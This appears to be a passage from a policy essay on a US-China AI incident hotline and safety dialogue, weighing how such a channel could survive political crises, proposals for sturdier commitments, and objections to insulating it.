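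In *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, Kimmel warns that what happened with the balloon call of 2023 could also happen with an AI hotline during a politically sensitive incident. Kimmel is a former American diplomat, and others who have dealt with Chinese crisis lines would probably find the warning familiar.

An AI alert could still work better than Lloyd Austin's call about the balloon, which the Chinese defence minister could block by refusing to speak. If Washington sends a written technical description of how a model is malfunctioning, Chinese engineers can act on it without a conversation, even while their foreign ministry stays silent in public. Beijing would also have a stronger reason to read it, since the malfunction might threaten Chinese networks, whereas the balloon was already in the sea when Austin called. This assumes that the line carries written messages to people who understand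 them, which neither government has announced.

The hardest case is an incident during a Taiwan crisis. Karson and Koh would reserve the line for shared risks, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, and would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. But if an AI agent began disabling port computers in both countries a few days after a disputed visit, the two governments might not know in the first hours which kind of event it was.

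The government whose model caused the damage, whether Washington or Beijing, might also hesitate to send a warning, because an alert could expose a weakness during a confrontation or reveal something about a company's most advanced unreleased system. The Pentagon publicly disclosed that the balloon call was refused, but if a government never sends an AI alert, the other side may never find out that the line failed.

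### Proposals for a sturdier channel

China Daily reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the next round would turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue". Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS publication, proposes a standing body modelled partly on the maritime safety talks. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

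The maritime safety talks only partly support this argument. They continued after the EP-3 collision, but disputes interrupted them in 2007, 2020 and 2022, though they later resumed. Fixed dates would make it harder for the AI dialogue to lapse unnoticed, but they would not stop Beijing from suspending it. The 2017 dialogues ended despite having a yearly schedule.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of the incident line with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with leading AI developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Officials would use the line regularly for non-emergency messages. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes starting with limited information, including incidents that are already public, according to China Daily. Regular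 use would at least show, before a crisis, whether anyone was reading the messages.

The contacts would also need to know what to report. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that the two governments agree on a way to define urgent safety concerns. Even with a good definition, a Chinese technical official might be unable to reply during a political freeze without permission from superiors. Karson and Koh hope to avoid this by letting alerts reach experts without first going through political channels, but Beijing would have to grant that permission in advance.

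**The two governments could promise in writing to keep alerts open.** Wang Yi's 2020 proposal for a list of protected subjects was based on a similar idea. Karson and Koh want formal recognition for the line but would keep its use voluntary, so a government could stay silent without breaking a commitment. A stronger promise could require each side to acknowledge an alert within, say, two hours, whatever else was in dispute.

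Such a promise should be easy to check. Kimmel points to a pledge from Xi's 2015 state visit that neither government would support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages". Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the pledge proved unenforceable. A deadline for acknowledging a message avoids that problem because checking whether it was met doesn't require judging intent. Beijing could still miss the deadline, but it could not plausibly blame a busy schedule.

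Karson and Koh prefer that civilian agencies host the AI dialogue because military institutions may be especially sensitive to political shocks. The climate talks reopened more than a year before the defence policy talks, which gives their view some support. But civilian channels are not safe either, since China halted five of them in 2022.

Moving the whole dialogue to the diplomats would protect it from a cancelled trade round but make it easier to suspend over Taiwan. It would probably be better to leave the dialogue with Bessent and He and give the incident line to technical agencies. This would follow the advice in the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* to divide large disputes into more manageable issues. The line could then stay open if the trade talks stopped, and the dialogue would keep whatever protection the talks provide.

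### Objections to protecting it

One objection to insulating a channel is that a government gives up leverage by doing so. Wang Yi took roughly this view of the climate talks in 2021. Karson and Koh identify a related American concern, that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part.

They reply that neither side gains by using the line as leverage if both fear the same incidents, and they see signs of this shared fear. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". In the United States, the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model appear to have made the Trump administration take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. This is a good argument for incident alerts, but a weaker one for the broader dialogue, which Washington may still want more than Beijing does. The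 leverage gained from suspending cooperation is also easy to overrate, since China's suspensions of 2008 and 2010 mostly failed to stop arms sales.

A protected line might also encourage risky behaviour. Beijing believes military crisis lines do this, according to Yun Sun and Colin Kahl. With AI, the worry would be that Washington might conduct riskier cyber operations if it could explain an accident afterwards. In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine (2024) is more concerned about misunderstandings that fuel needless escalation in a crisis.

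The narrow scope Karson and Koh propose answers part of the objection, because a line limited to technical facts about accidents would not cover hostile state operations. A company is also unlikely to release a dangerous model just because two governments can discuss the damage. Karson and Koh cautiously note that, after the May summit, Xi called for making good use of diplomatic and military communication channels. Beijing's old suspicion may therefore be weaker for AI, though one friendly sentence is weak evidence.

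The most serious doubt is whether the dialogue will produce anything worth protecting. Kimmel describes American sceptics who think China gives up very little in direct talks and gains from dragging them out. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate the chance of productive talks on twelve subjects. The former officials put the chance above even for only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. The survey cannot settle the question, because it covered only thirteen people, drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals.

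Kimmel still favours talks, starting with information about shared dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues from a Chinese perspective for practical cooperation alongside competition. According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for now but thinks the two sides could discuss standards and guidelines.

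Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defends talking even when it produces no agreement. She said that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But she also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to share less at the next session.
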